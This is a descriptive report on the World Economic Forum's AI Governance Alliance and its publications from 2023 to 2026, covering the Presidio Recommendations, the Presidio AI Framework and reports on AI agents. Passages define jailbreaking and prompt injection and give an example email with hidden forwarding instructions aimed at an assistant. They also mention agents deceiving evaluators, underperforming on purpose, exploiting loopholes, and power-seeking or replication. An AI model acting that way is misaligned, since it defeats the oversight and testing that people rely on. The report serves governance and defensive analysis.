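# The World Economic Forum's AI Governance Alliance: founding, members and publications since 2023

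## The 2023 summit, the Presidio Recommendations and the launch of the alliance

The World Economic Forum launched the AI Governance Alliance in June 2023 to give guidance on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content on request. Its members are companies, governments, academics and civil-society organizations, and they meet and write reports. The alliance has no legal powers. The Forum has since renamed it the AI Global Alliance.

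The Forum is a non-profit foundation based just outside Geneva. Klaus Schwab, a German engineer, founded it in 1971, and it is best known for the meeting of political and business leaders it holds each January in Davos. It cannot pass laws, inspect companies or fine anyone, so its guidance is not binding, even on companies that help write it. The Forum also does not always endorse what it publishes. The World Economic Forum's *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025) includes a disclaimer that the findings do not necessarily represent the views of the Forum or of all its members and partners.

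### An earlier alliance

The Forum had tried something similar before. In 2019 it created a Global AI Council to steer its work on AI, with members including Uber's chief executive and Microsoft's Brad Smith, as VentureBeat reported. On 28 January 2021 it launched the Global AI Action Alliance, which brought together more than 100 companies, governments, international organizations, non-profits and academics. The World Economic Forum's *Media Fact Sheet and FAQ Global AI Action Alliance* (2021) described it as a "project accelerator" for the adoption of inclusive, trusted and transparent AI. Arvind Krishna, the head of IBM, and Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, co-chaired its steering committee. The foundation funded the new body with a $500,000 grant, and IBM promised to share its in-house method for reviewing the ethics of AI projects.

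It is less clear what became of the Global AI Action Alliance. The foundation later renewed its support with another $500,000, announced in *Foundation awards $9.7M to democratize data and harness the power of AI*. There is little record of the alliance after that. It belonged to the Forum's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, its arm for technology policy, yet the chapters on that centre in the Forum's *Annual Report 2021-2022* (2022) and *Annual Report 2022-2023* (2023) do not name it. Kay Firth-Butterfield, who had directed the Forum's AI work at the 2021 launch, was running a different organization, the Centre for Trustworthy Technology, by June 2023. The timeline in the Forum's *About the AI Global Alliance* begins in June 2023 and lists no predecessor. The Forum seems never to have announced an end to the 2021 alliance. Most likely it lapsed, and the Forum started its second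 alliance on AI without a public account of what the first had done.

### The summit in the Presidio

Generative AI prompted the Forum to start again. In March 2023, more than 1,000 technologists, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, signed an open letter urging AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Schwab and Cathy Li, the Forum's head of AI, discussed the letter in *The key to responsible AI development* (*Oman Observer*, 2023). They took no side on the pause, but saw the dispute over it as a sign that companies and governments needed shared guidelines soon, and they offered a summit in San Francisco as the place to begin.

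The summit, titled "Responsible AI Leadership: A Global Summit on Generative AI", opened on 26 April, the day their article appeared, and lasted three days. The Forum and AI Commons, a non-profit supported by AI practitioners, academics and NGOs, hosted it at the Forum's centre in the Presidio, a former military post in San Francisco. More than 100 people took part. The co-chairs were Pascale Fung of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Francesca Rossi of IBM, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela of LinkedIn and Amir Banifatemi of AI Commons.

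The Presidio Recommendations had a steering committee of eight, including three of the best-known researchers in the field, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Peter Norvig of Google. Six of the eight worked for companies (three for Meta, two for Google, one for Sony) and two for universities. The wider list of contributors is more mixed and includes Singapore's minister of communications, officials from the US Departments of State and Homeland Security, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, and staff of Microsoft, Apple, Amazon, ByteDance and the Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group. Nobody on it came from Anthropic or OpenAI, whose ChatGPT had done the most to start the discussion.

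The Forum first reported the results on 1 May in *Breaking Down Barriers* (2023), which grouped them under transparency, accountability, global access and open innovation. It published the finished text, *The Presidio Recommendations on Responsible Generative AI* (2023), on 14 June. The text has three themes and thirty recommendations, and lists four Forum staff members, including Li, as authors.

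According to their introduction, the recommendations came out of panel discussions and working sessions "through a bottom-up process", in which participants reached consensus "on critical areas". They give no other details of the method. They report no vote, no rule for what counted as consensus and no dissent, and they do not show how much support each recommendation had. AI Commons, in *Responsible Generative AI Leadership Summit* (2023), described the participants more modestly as "proposing" recommendations. LeCun's or Bengio's name on the committee is therefore evidence that he helped to guide the summit, but only weak evidence that he agreed with any one of the thirty recommendations.

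### Thirty recommendations

The first sixteen recommendations concern how developers build and release generative AI. They cover shared terminology, public understanding of what the models can and cannot do, human values, testing, red teams, release, user feedback, tracing models and their output, outside review, "sandboxes" (controlled settings where developers and regulators can test a system together) and copyright. Numbers 17 to 21 cover open innovation and international collaboration: joint research between universities and companies, a shared registry, open access to resources, technical standards and a global initiative on governance. The last nine concern social progress and include support for displaced workers, AI literacy, computing power for poorly funded researchers, expertise inside governments, access in developing countries and language models for neglected languages.

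None of the thirty recommendations addresses the pause, and the existential risks that Schwab and Li had mentioned in April do not appear in the text.

Under recommendation 13, which goes furthest, policy-makers and businesses should create a step-by-step review of AI models and products, before and after public release, modelled on clinical trials or car manufacturing. Clinical trials are a demanding model because a drug company tests a new medicine on a few volunteers, then on larger groups, and a regulator can keep it off the market if the results are bad. The Presidio Recommendations also propose "an independent auditor or international agency" to oversee the reviews, so that evaluations are uniform and monitoring is continuous, and add that governments could use certification or licensing.

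If governments had adopted this recommendation, developers might have needed permission to sell a model, a large change from practice in 2023. But it omits most of the details needed to make it work. It sets no threshold for which models need review, and it does not describe the stages or what should happen when a model fails one. It lists an auditor hired by a company and an agency set up by treaty between states as alternatives, though the two are very different. The wording is also weaker for licensing, which "could" be used, than for an overseer, which "should" exist. Because policy-makers and businesses share the duty, each can wait for the other to act. Still, the recommendation is easier to check than most of the others, because anyone could find out whether a given country has such a review.

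Recommendations 10 and 11 are the easiest to turn into rules, because each names who should act and describes an outcome that an outsider could test. Under number 10, companies that develop AI-generated content are responsible for tracing how it was made and documenting its provenance (its origin and history), so that users can tell it from human work. An outsider could test this by looking for the provenance record. Under number 11, people in virtual environments should know whether they are dealing with a human or a machine, and AI providers should build the means to tell them. An outsider could test this by starting a chat. The one example given for number 11, watermarking, is a slightly odd fit because a watermark is a signal inside a piece of content, which suits images and text better than a live exchange, where a plain notice would do.

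Red teaming, in recommendation 6, means having people attack a system to find its weak points. The Presidio Recommendations call for it at every stage from design to release, with teams that mix genders, backgrounds, experiences and perspectives, on the reasoning that a more varied group will notice more kinds of failure. An outsider could find out whether a company uses red teams, but would find it harder to judge whether it uses them well, because the recommendation sets no minimum effort and doesn't require companies to publish the findings or fix the problems found.

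Recommendation 7, "Adopt transparent release strategies", is weaker than its title. Under it, AI producers should be accountable for releasing models responsibly, without compromising safety, and should plan for this from the first idea of a product. This is nearly circular, because the Presidio Recommendations do not define a responsible release or list anything a producer must disclose. They also do not address the hardest question about release, whether a company should let anyone download a powerful model.

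The recommendations on openness lean towards sharing. Under number 18, producers and researchers should contribute to a common, open registry of source code, models, datasets, tools and benchmarks for the research community. Number 19 adds frameworks for sharing data, code, models and research findings, and possibly a long-term public-private project to give open access to computing power and pre-trained models as a "digital public good". Both name who should contribute, but not who would host or fund the work. The registry is also in tension with number 7, because a producer can no longer withdraw a model that anyone can copy. The word "responsible" glosses over this tension, so people who favour open models and people who fear them could both sign the recommendations.

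Under the heading "Establish a global AI governance initiative", recommendation 21 is only that policy-makers "should consider devoting efforts towards creating" one. A government could therefore follow it by considering the idea, without taking any action. The initiative would gather experts from many fields, widen access to infrastructure and help countries harmonize their responses to AI risks, but it would have no stated powers.

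Some of the other recommendations don't specify who should carry them out. Number 24 is to foster "critical, computational and responsible" thinking, and number 25 is to address the influence of generative AI on society. Number 3, on aligning models with human values, amounts to a request that developers join discussions about values. A few are firmer and could be checked against laws or budgets: that legislators revise copyright law (16), that policy-makers spend more on research infrastructure (27), and that public and private bodies pay for datasets in underrepresented languages (30). None of the thirty includes a deadline, a sum of money or a penalty, possibly because more than 100 people from rival companies, ministries and campaign groups had to agree on them in three days.

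### The launch and the first papers

The World Economic Forum (2023) announced the alliance on 15 June, the day after it published the recommendations. The Forum said the alliance's primary goal was to "formulate and implement practical recommendations" on how to design, build and use generative AI responsibly. Implementing them was an ambitious goal, since the alliance can only persuade others to act. The alliance resembled the global initiative of recommendation 21 in its aims and mix of people, although that recommendation was addressed to policy-makers rather than the Forum.

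The Forum's announcement quoted four senior executives welcoming the launch: Brad Smith of Microsoft, Kent Walker of Google, Nick Clegg of Meta and Gary Cohn of IBM. Clegg argued for open development, "not just behind-closed-doors in Silicon Valley", which was also Meta's commercial position. The only other person quoted was Jeremy Jurgens, the Forum's managing director, so the announcement included no ministers, academics or campaigners.

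Jurgens, in *We must come together to ensure an AI future that works for all*, gave the reasoning. The United Nations, the OECD, the G7 and others had already made proposals on AI, he wrote, and single countries were trying out rules of their own, but the technology was moving too fast for governments to manage without companies. He divided the work into three tracks, each with its own working group:

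- "Safe systems and technologies" would handle the technical side, including shared terms, benchmarks, traceability and methods of evaluation.
- "Sustainable applications and transformation" would teach leaders in business and government to use generative AI well and to limit its risks.
- "Resilient governance and regulation" would work with policy-makers on ethical frameworks and regulatory measures.

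According to the World Economic Forum's *Annual Report 2023-2024* (2024), the safety track convened chief science officers and AI producers, and the applications track engaged leaders from different industries. The Forum mentioned academia and civil society only in describing the governance track. If that description is complete, the safety track did not include the people most likely to press for independent checks on models.

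The members and other experts met in San Francisco on 13–15 November 2023. The World Economic Forum's *AI Governance Summit* (2023) describes the summit's aim as formulating "concrete action plans". More than 200 people came, twice as many as in April. They included Andrew Ng, the founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, and Sara Hooker of the AI developer Cohere, according to the World Economic Forum's *2023 was the year we all got to know AI* (2023).

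The summit's results were less concrete than advertised. According to the World Economic Forum's *Global Leaders Advance Responsible AI Development at Governance Summit* (2023), participants called for a robust international framework for AI governance and for wider access to data, cloud services and computing power in developing countries. They also discussed open release, which recommendation 7 had not addressed, but concluded only that it needed clear definitions and careful thought about its benefits and downsides. The Forum's summary contains no action plan with names or dates, and it mentions neither the independent auditor nor the licensing from recommendation 13. Participants may well have raised these proposals during the three days, since a press release covers only a small part of the discussion, but the Forum did not include them among the main results.

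In December 2023 IBM and Meta launched the similarly named AI Alliance, a coalition of companies, universities and research institutes that promotes open AI development. It has no organizational tie to the Forum's alliance, although both companies had welcomed the launch of the Forum's alliance in June.

Each of the three tracks produced its first paper for the January 2024 Davos meeting, and the World Economic Forum (2024) released all three on 18 January. The governance track's paper, *Generative AI Governance*, covers national approaches and international coordination. *Unlocking Value from Generative AI*, from the second track, is for organizations that want to adopt the technology. The Forum had by then renamed that track "Responsible applications and transformation". The safety track's paper, the *Presidio AI Framework*, covers where in a model's life its safeguards belong. It is separate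 from the thirty Presidio Recommendations and more technical. Li (2024) presented the three papers and appealed to partners to help close the digital divide.

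## Guidance on safe models and AI agents

The *Presidio AI Framework* (2024), which the World Economic Forum wrote with IBM Consulting, was the first paper from the alliance's safety track. It is about how companies should divide responsibility for the safety of foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks. The company that trains such a model is often not the one that offers it to customers. A bank might take a model from OpenAI, adjust it to answer questions about mortgages and build it into an app. If the app then reveals one customer's details to another, it is not obvious which company should have prevented it.

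### Actors and phases

The framework has four main actors. A model creator designs, trains and releases the model, and a model adapter tailors it to a particular task. A model user uses the model directly through the creator's interface, such as ChatGPT. An application user uses an adapted model through someone else's product. In the mortgage example, OpenAI is the creator, the bank is the adapter and the customer is the application user.

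The Forum adds two secondary groups. Validators within the creator's or adapter's organization test the model, and outside auditors certify it. The auditors resemble the independent overseer in recommendation 13, but the framework gives them no power to stop a release.

A model's life begins with data management, in which creators work out what data they have and how they can legally use that data. It may be public, shared with people's consent, copyrighted or private. In the building phase, creators design and train the model, check its performance and approve it. In the release phase, they decide how much access to give others.

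After a model is released, model users can start typing prompts immediately, while adapters first assess the risks of their intended use, then choose a model and a way to adapt it. They can write careful instructions, have the system look up relevant documents before it answers, or train the model further on examples of the task. The adapted model then goes into an application.

### Five degrees of release

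The Forum sorts releases into five types, using a scale from work by Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It does not define each type, so the second column below gives their usual meanings. An API lets other software send requests to a model, and weights are the numbers a model learns in training.

| Release | Access | Benefit | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Only the creator can use the model directly | The creator controls its use and can protect data; responsibility is clearer | Outsiders can see little of the design and can hardly audit it |
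| Hosted | People use the model through the creator's interface | The creator can block answers to sensitive questions and learn from tracked use | Outsiders have little insight into the model's decisions |
| API | Other companies' software can call the model | Others can adapt and study the model and find flaws, while the creator keeps control | Attackers can infer details of the model |
| Downloadable | People can copy parts of the model, usually the weights | Adapters and users see more and can modify the model | Misuse is easier, users may bypass guardrails and the creator struggles to track use |
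| Fully open | Weights, code and documentation are public | Anyone can audit the model and improve its safety | Misuse is likelier, bad actors can copy the model and accountability is unclear |

The move from hosted or API access to downloadable weights is a much larger step than the others on the scale. Once people have downloaded the weights, the creator can no longer fix a fault, add a filter or switch the model off. The Forum mentions that downloaded models are hard to track, but does not single out this step as the one a creator cannot reverse. It also does not recommend any of the five types, and it left the policy dispute over open models to the governance track.

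### Guardrails and their limits

Guardrails can be technical, such as an automatic filter, or procedural, such as a rule that staff follow. The Forum describes two common guardrails for each of the building, release and adaptation phases.

The first guardrail in the building phase is red teaming, which the Presidio Recommendations had also called for. For foundation models, the tests should cover output that is false or toxic or that reveals private information, attempts to get the model to break its rules ("jailbreaking") and hidden instructions in the text it is given ("prompt injection"). The Forum acknowledges that red teaming works for known weaknesses but may miss unknown ones, especially before a mass release.

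The second is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate the model's answers, a "reward model" learns to predict their ratings, and the creator trains the main model to give answers with high predicted ratings. The raters can introduce new biases, and the generated data raise questions of privacy and security. Creators can also save a lot of time by using language models to write the attacks or supply the feedback. The Forum warns that this may bring vulnerabilities nobody has yet fully identified.

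At release, the creator can publish documentation of the model's data, design and limits, so that adapters can judge whether it suits their purpose. It is hard to decide which facts are useful and how much a company must disclose when it regards some of them as trade secrets. The creator can also restrict use by forbidding certain purposes in the licence, tracking users, or using tools that block harmful requests. The Forum notes a need for common licence standards and better blocking tools. The framework's table also suggests that people who download a model may be able to bypass these tools.

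A model's output can worsen as the data it receives change, so adapters can monitor for this drift by comparing its performance after launch with what they expected. This is the only one of the six guardrails for which the Forum lists no limitation, though monitoring detects a decline only after it has begun. Adapters can also watermark output, but people can remove a watermark or paraphrase the text.

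### Shifting left

The framework's main advice is to put guardrails in earlier. Software engineers call this "shifting left", because they draw a project as a line from left to right and move testing towards the start. The Forum applies it in three places:

- From release to building: the creator adds guardrails while building the model and records facts about the model and its data along the way.
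- From adaptation or use to release: the creator adds further guardrails, sets norms for use and writes full documentation before others start work.
- From application to adaptation: the adapter adds guardrails for the particular use before the model goes into a product, and documents them for the application's users.

The Forum uses personal data as its example of what happens otherwise. In some countries people can ask a company to delete their data from a model. Suppose a woman discovers that a chatbot can recite her home address and asks the model's creator to remove it. The creator can't delete a single entry, as it could in an ordinary database, because training spreads what the model has learned across its weights. It may have to remove her data from the training set and train the model again, which is very expensive. An adapter that has built a product on the model usually can't do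 this and can only try to keep the address out of the model's responses. A filter that looks for the exact address will miss it if a user asks for it backwards or in another alphabet.

The example supports the principle of shifting left better than it supports the Forum's choice of guardrails. Leaving the address out before training would have been far easier, but none of the six guardrails would do this. Red teaming can detect that a model reveals personal information only once the model exists, and documentation records what went into the model without removing any of it.

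### What the framework leaves out

The framework is more useful for dividing up work than for deciding whether a model is safe, because it doesn't rank risks. The Forum lists plagiarism, deepfakes and the creation of biologically harmful compounds together as misuses that may become more likely as access widens. A model creator worried about dangerous compounds would make very different decisions about release from one worried about plagiarism, and the framework doesn't help creators choose.

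The framework also sets no safety thresholds, so a company could follow all its advice and still release a dangerous model. It recommends red teaming, for example, but does not help a model's creator decide how many successful jailbreaks are too many. It does not cover government regulation, because the governance track was addressing that separately.

The Forum promised "a more exhaustive list of known and novel guardrails" and a checklist for putting the framework into practice. Neither seems to have been published, and neither is in the Forum's timeline of the alliance, which runs to June 2026. The track now has a new name, and its page, the Forum's *Frontier AI Systems and Capabilities*, lists only one publication, a playbook on AI agents. The playbook and the track's two earlier reports on agents contain lists of safeguards, and the playbook also has checklists, but they are mainly for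 companies that deploy agents. None of the three cites the *Presidio AI Framework*. The track most likely dropped the promised work when it shifted its focus to agents.

### From types of agent to profiles

An AI agent takes actions, such as booking a flight or changing a file, to reach a goal, whereas a plain chatbot only answers questions. The track and Capgemini, a consulting firm, co-wrote all three of the track's reports on agents.

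The World Economic Forum's *Navigating the AI Frontier*, published in December 2024, introduces AI agents and classifies them by how they decide, using types from a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. Simple reflex agents follow fixed rules, like a spam filter that looks for keywords. Model-based reflex agents also keep track of what they cannot currently sense, like a robot vacuum cleaner with a map. Goal-based agents plan ahead, like a chess program. Utility-based agents weigh competing goals, like a self-driving car balancing speed against comfort and safety. In multi-agent systems, several agents cooperate, compete or negotiate.

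The primer describes several ways an agent can fail. An agent may lack the ability to do its task, or it may be very able but pursue the wrong goal. It might exploit a loophole in its instructions, or apply a learned goal to a situation where the goal does not fit. It might also appear to share its developers' aims during testing while having different ones ("deceptive alignment"). The remedies are much vaguer, and include monitoring an agent's behaviour, educating the public and writing clear ethical guidelines. The Forum itself called the paper a first step.

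A year later, the World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2025) replaced this ordered list of types with a profile that describes an agent by its function, role (specialist or generalist), predictability, autonomy, authority, use case and environment. The most useful distinction is between autonomy, the freedom to decide how to pursue a goal, and authority, the permission to act. An agent that plans a whole trip but can only read a calendar has a lot of autonomy but little authority. A company can reduce either without changing the model.

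The Forum's simplest example is a robot vacuum cleaner, which it rates as a specialist with medium autonomy and low authority in a moderately complex home. A personal assistant that handles email, scheduling and web searches is a generalist, and it needs more oversight as it moves from drafting messages to sending them. The rating scales have labelled ends but no marked points between them, so two companies could rate the same agent differently. The example of full autonomy is a rather modest customer service agent that resolves queries from a company's knowledge base.

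To evaluate an agent, a company should use measures such as its success rate, errors, tool use and handling of unusual cases. The report mentions three public benchmarks, including SWE-bench, which tests whether an agent can fix real problems in open-source software. According to the report, however, such benchmarks use predefined tasks and rarely include the unclear goals and changing workflows of real offices. An agent should therefore pass tests in a sandbox that imitates the real work, then operate under close monitoring before going into full use.

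The company uses the evidence from these tests in a five-step risk assessment. It defines the context, identifies the risks, analyses the likelihood and severity of each, compares the results with its own limits and manages what remains. For a self-driving car, the report proposes scores that combine likelihood and impact and give weight to the car's autonomy and authority, but it does not specify the weights or an acceptable score. The Forum admits that setting such limits "remains a central challenge".

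The report lists nine safeguards for every agent, including access limited to what the task requires, a log of all actions, a unique identifier, human oversight and a way to continue the work manually if the agent fails. Riskier agents need stronger controls. In some cases a person must approve each action, and in others the agent acts within set limits while a person watches and can intervene. The report describes the nine safeguards in detail but the stronger controls only in general terms.

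### Authorizing an agent

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action*, a playbook published in May 2026, says that organizations understand what an agent can do but struggle to define what it should be allowed to do. It bases this on interviews and workshops with the track's members and gives no figures for how common the problem is. It proposes an Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP), a written authorization for one agent system in one workflow. A company that uses the same agent in several workflows needs a separate ACAP for each.

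The company fills in the record in three phases (design, deployment and monitoring), and the agent cannot move to the next phase until the named owners approve the sections due. The playbook has no full worked example, so the table below uses the personal assistant from the 2025 report. The first two columns follow the playbook, and the third is an illustration.

| Section | What it records | Entry for a personal assistant |
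|---|---|---|
| A. Identity and scope | Purpose, limits and owner | Manages one executive's diary and email, but not contracts |
| B. Operating context | Users, systems, data and jurisdictions | Company email and calendar, with clients' personal data |
| C. Authority and consequential events | What the agent may do, may do on conditions or must not do | May read and draft; needs approval to send mail outside the company; must not delete mail |
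| D. Controls and enforcement | How the system enforces these limits | The mail server rejects outside messages that lack approval |
| E. Evaluation evidence and promotion gates | Tests for release and for any increase in authority | The assistant resists test emails that contain hidden instructions |
| F. Monitoring, incidents and change log | What the agent did and what has changed | A log of every message, with an alert for unusual bulk reading |
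| G. Sign-offs and re-authorization | Approvals and dates of review | The owner and a risk officer sign, and review any new tool |

Suppose an outsider sends an email with a hidden instruction to forward the executive's messages from the past month, and the assistant tries to obey. Section C requires approval for the forwarding, and under section D the mail server enforces this, so the messages are not forwarded unless the executive agrees. This protection does not depend on the model recognizing the trick. The log records what happened, and the company can then cut the assistant's permissions and add the attack to its tests.

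Human approval depends on the reviewer's attention, and an executive who approves two hundred messages a day may no longer be reading them. The playbook calls this problem a "supervision paradox" because agents can act faster than people can review, and tired reviewers tend to accept what the software proposes. It recommends saving human review for actions with serious consequences, rotating the reviewers and testing them on cases with known answers. At large scale, fixed rules in software can replace some human approvals.

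When one agent calls another, the playbook allows the second to take only the actions open to both. If a travel-booking agent can spend $500 but the assistant calling it can spend nothing, the assistant cannot use it to buy a ticket. Permissions therefore cannot grow along a chain of agents, which stops an agent from gaining power by calling a more powerful one.

However, under this rule an agent that coordinates ten specialists must hold every permission it gives them, which makes it a valuable target for attackers and conflicts with the principle of least access. Letting an agent request a payment that it could not make alone might be safer, but the rule as written seems to forbid this.

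### The agents of late 2026

Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they frequently work in teams. The 2024 primer is of little help to a company that uses them. A modern coding agent plans, remembers and weighs competing goals all at once, so classifying it by type would not help the company decide what access to give it. The 2025 profile remains more useful, but its coding example is an assistant that helps human programmers write and debug code. Its proposed tests still make sense for an agent that works alone for hours, but programmers' feedback reveals much less about such an agent.

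The 2026 playbook suits current agents best, though its limits on tools, data and spending will still matter when more capable models arrive. Its tests are less reliable. The playbook warns that agents may behave deceptively during evaluation or deliberately underperform, but gives no method for ruling this out. Recent models often identify a situation as a likely test, so the playbook's promotion gates give too much weight to good behaviour in a sandbox. Companies must also tie their test results to a particular version of the system. Developers release new models every few weeks, so a company that always wants the latest one would have to repeat its tests almost continuously, and many will be tempted to skip them.

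Agents from different companies, such as a buyer's agent and a seller's agent, may have different spending limits and approval rules, and no single authority can settle a conflict between them. The Forum's playbook describes early proposals for proving an agent's identity and permissions across companies, including an "agent passport", but offers no general way to resolve such conflicts.

The agent reports also place most of the work on the companies that deploy agents, whereas the *Presidio AI Framework* gave much of it to the model's creator. The change makes sense because only the deploying company, such as a bank, knows what its agent can reach in its own systems. But the playbook warns that many agents may share one foundation model, so a single weakness could affect all of them at once. It recommends authorizing and monitoring each deployment separately. That may limit the damage, but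 usually only the creator can repair the model, and the Forum's 2024 advice to fix faults at their source would serve these companies better than hundreds of separate ACAPs.

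## Guidance for companies and governments, and the move towards AI adoption

The World Economic Forum's *Unlocking Value from Generative AI*, one of three papers the alliance published in January 2024, is about deciding whether an AI system is worth having, which a company has to do before it decides how to control the system. The Forum wrote the paper with IBM Consulting, drawing on interviews and workshops.

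### Three tests for a proposed use

A company lists its possible uses of generative AI and puts each through three "evaluation gates", in any order. It then expands the best uses and reworks the rest.

- **Business impact:** The company asks whether the use serves its goals and whether generative AI is the right tool. A use may speed up work people already do, give them skills they lacked, such as writing code, or solve problems they could not solve before, such as designing new molecules.
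- **Operational readiness:** The company checks that it has accurate and secure data, skilled staff, enough computing power, a way for users to report errors and a record of the data and model behind each output.
- **Investment strategy:** The company chooses between an open-source model, a purchased one and one of its own. It counts the cost of lawyers and training as well as software, and asks whether other departments could reuse the result.

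Suppose an insurer wants a tool that summarizes claims for its staff. The tool would probably pass the first gate, because reading claims takes a lot of time. It might fail the second if nobody could trace a wrong summary back to its source. At the third, the insurer might find that buying a model costs less than building one, but that the supplier's terms forbid using it for insurance decisions.

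The gates have no scores or minimum standards, so they work as a checklist for discussion. The readiness gate covers some risks, but the Forum asks companies to consider a use's effects on jobs, its false output and its energy consumption only after they have selected it. The *Presidio AI Framework*, published the same day, advises companies to add safeguards earlier.

The Forum gives six examples of generative AI in use. Brex, which issues corporate cards, built an assistant with OpenAI and Scale AI that classifies expenses and writes the notes that tax rules require. The assistant "fully handles" 51% of card swipes. Insilico Medicine used generative AI to find a drug candidate for a lung disease in under 18 months, at a tenth of the usual cost.

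The Brex figure comes from the company's press page. For Insilico, the Forum cites the company's announcement and an article from Nature Research Media. The Forum does not report checking either claim, and Brex's chief strategy officer belonged to the working group that commented on the drafts. The 51% is hard to interpret without an error rate, because expenses the assistant misfiles still count as handled. Insilico's candidate drug had reached the second phase of clinical trials, but its quick discovery does not show that it works.

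### Accountability, trust, scale and staff

For accountability, the Forum considers an AI ethics council "indispensable for any organization", though a small company could use an outside one. The Forum does not give the council power to stop a project, so managers could go ahead against its advice. Even a company that has bought no generative AI needs policies on it, because its staff are probably using it on their own devices.

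The Forum's advice on trust relies heavily on communications teams to explain what the technology can and cannot do and to "shape a cohesive narrative" about it. The Forum does not ask for published error rates, although customers would learn more from them.

The Forum advises companies that want to scale up AI to begin with small, simple uses. Operations teams should then spread the ones that work and watch for effects on other departments. Personnel managers should take part from the start, and employees should help choose the uses. Citing the International Labour Organization, the Forum warns that some clerical jobs, traditionally held by women, may disappear, particularly in developing countries. Its main remedy is retraining, but it has no advice for a company that has fewer new jobs than retrained people.

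### Four approaches to regulation

The World Economic Forum collaborated with Accenture on *Generative AI Governance* (2024), the companion paper for governments. It mostly describes the policies and disputes of January 2024, and it sorts national approaches into four kinds.

| Approach | Method | Advantage | Difficulty | Example in January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-based | Stricter duties for uses that could do more harm | Duties are in proportion to the risk | Assessing risk is complex | EU: provisional agreement on the AI Act |
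| Rules-based | Detailed requirements | Regulators can enforce them consistently | Rigid rules raise costs | China: interim measures on generative AI services |
| Principles-based | Broad principles that companies interpret | Companies can adapt to new technology | Interpretations differ and enforcement is unreliable | Canada: voluntary code of conduct |
| Outcomes-based | Measurable results, by any method | Compliance can be cheaper | Outcomes may be vague and responsibility diffuse | Japan: governance guidelines |

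These approaches would treat software that ranks job applicants differently. A risk-based law might class hiring as high-risk and add duties for it, while a rules-based one would list the exact tests an employer must run. A principles-based code would require the employer to be fair but let it decide how. An outcomes-based one might require similar error rates for men and women and let the employer choose the method. The Forum notes that countries can mix these approaches, and several have since changed theirs. The EU's AI Act took effect in 2024, and Japan now has an AI Promotion Act as well as guidelines.

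The Forum also describes two disputes as they stood at the time. The first is about existential risk. Some argue that humans could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI, while others reply that this is speculative and draws money and regulators away from harms that scientists have already studied. The second is about whether to address present harms first. Supporters argue that these harms fall hardest on marginalized people and that dealing with them will also address the long-term risks. Critics fear that governments will neglect dangers outside their usual policy goals.

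Some work on present harms could also reduce long-term ones, since independent testing might reveal both bias and dangerous abilities. But fairer hiring software would not help keep an autonomous system under control, so governments probably need separate work on present and long-term harms.

The second dispute is about open models. The *Presidio AI Framework* covers the safety arguments, weighing outside scrutiny against misuse and loss of control. The governance paper adds the economic arguments that open models encourage competition, while closed models protect trade secrets but concentrate power and knowledge in a few rich organizations. The Forum takes no side in either dispute, so the alliance's first three papers leave the policy question on open models unsettled.

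The Forum wants to include poorer countries at every stage of AI development and governance. It cites a 2023 study in which 114 of 193 countries, almost all in the Global South, had no national AI strategy. These countries also lack computing power, data in their own languages and trained specialists. The Forum warns that without a larger role, they will only consume AI or supply cheap digital labour for it.

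The number of strategies is a crude measure, since a government can publish a strategy without being able to enforce anything. The Forum's point about severely underfunded regulators is more informative. But its remedy is vague, since it calls for "co-governance" without proposing how many seats poorer countries should have on any governing body or who should pay for their computing power.

### What the October 2024 report asks of governments

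The World Economic Forum's *Governance in the Age of Generative AI* (October 2024), also with Accenture, is much more prescriptive. The January paper had already called for international cooperation, compatible standards and regulatory sandboxes, but most of the October report's detailed recommendations, which fall under three pillars, are new.

Under "Harness past", governments should find out what existing laws on privacy, copyright, consumer protection and competition cover before they write new ones. They should also settle conflicts between those laws. For example, privacy law may require a bank to collect as little personal data as possible, while rules against money laundering require it to investigate its clients thoroughly. If the bank uses generative AI for those investigations, it needs to know how to satisfy both.

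Governments should then clarify who is responsible when AI causes harm, taking into account each company's control, influence and resources. They should also require ways to trace an output to its origin. Before creating an AI agency, they should check whether existing regulators can do the job. The Forum reports that some experts want a central agency for the most capable models, while others expect industry to capture such an agency more easily and think that sector regulators know their fields better.

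"Build present" covers the roles of companies, universities and civil-society groups. Governments could reward responsible companies with tax breaks, grants and public contracts, and could consider making companies spend a fixed share of their research budgets on responsible AI governance or training. They should give universities access to data and computing power, and pay civil-society groups to assess the effects of AI independently. Civil-society groups should also be on task forces from the start, because they often join too late to influence the work.

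"Plan future" asks governments to train officials, watch for new AI capabilities and rehearse several possible futures. Dubai, for instance, ranks its government agencies on how well they do this. Regulators could also write rules with goals, measures of success and thresholds for revision, so that they revise a rule when its effects differ from what they intended. The report ends with six areas for international cooperation: standards, safety, risks, prohibitions, shared knowledge and infrastructure. It calls for treaties or similar agreements to prohibit specific forms of AI research and use, but does not say which forms.

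The October report partly revives recommendation 13 of the Presidio Recommendations, which had proposed reviewing AI in stages, like a new medicine. It advises governments to set standards for entering the market and procedures for changes after approval. However, it asks them only to "encourage" independent audits and does not specify who would grant approval. In the dispute over existential risk, the report leans slightly towards prioritising present harms. It warns against putting long-term risks ahead of them but not against the reverse, even though it lists power-seeking and autonomous replication among the abilities that larger models may develop.

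The number of tasks is a more practical problem, because a ministry with three AI specialists could not attempt half of them and the Forum does not rank them. Such a ministry would do best to start with the first pillar, since enforcing an existing law is usually quicker than passing a new one.

### The playbook on responsible AI

The World Economic Forum's *Advancing Responsible AI Innovation* (2025), published in September 2025, turns from writing rules to putting them into practice. It contains nine "plays" in three groups:

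- **Strategy:** adopt a long-term plan for responsible AI, govern data well and prepare for disruption.
- **Governance:** appoint a senior leader, manage risks in context, and report on practices and incidents.
- **Development and use:** design responsibly by default, use software to extend safeguards, and train staff and help them into new work.

Each play pairs actions for companies with actions for governments. For incidents, a company should decide in advance which failures it will investigate or disclose, while the government standardizes the reports and offers some legal protection to companies that file them. The pairing makes sense because a company that is alone in disclosing its failures takes on legal risk and embarrassment that its competitors avoid.

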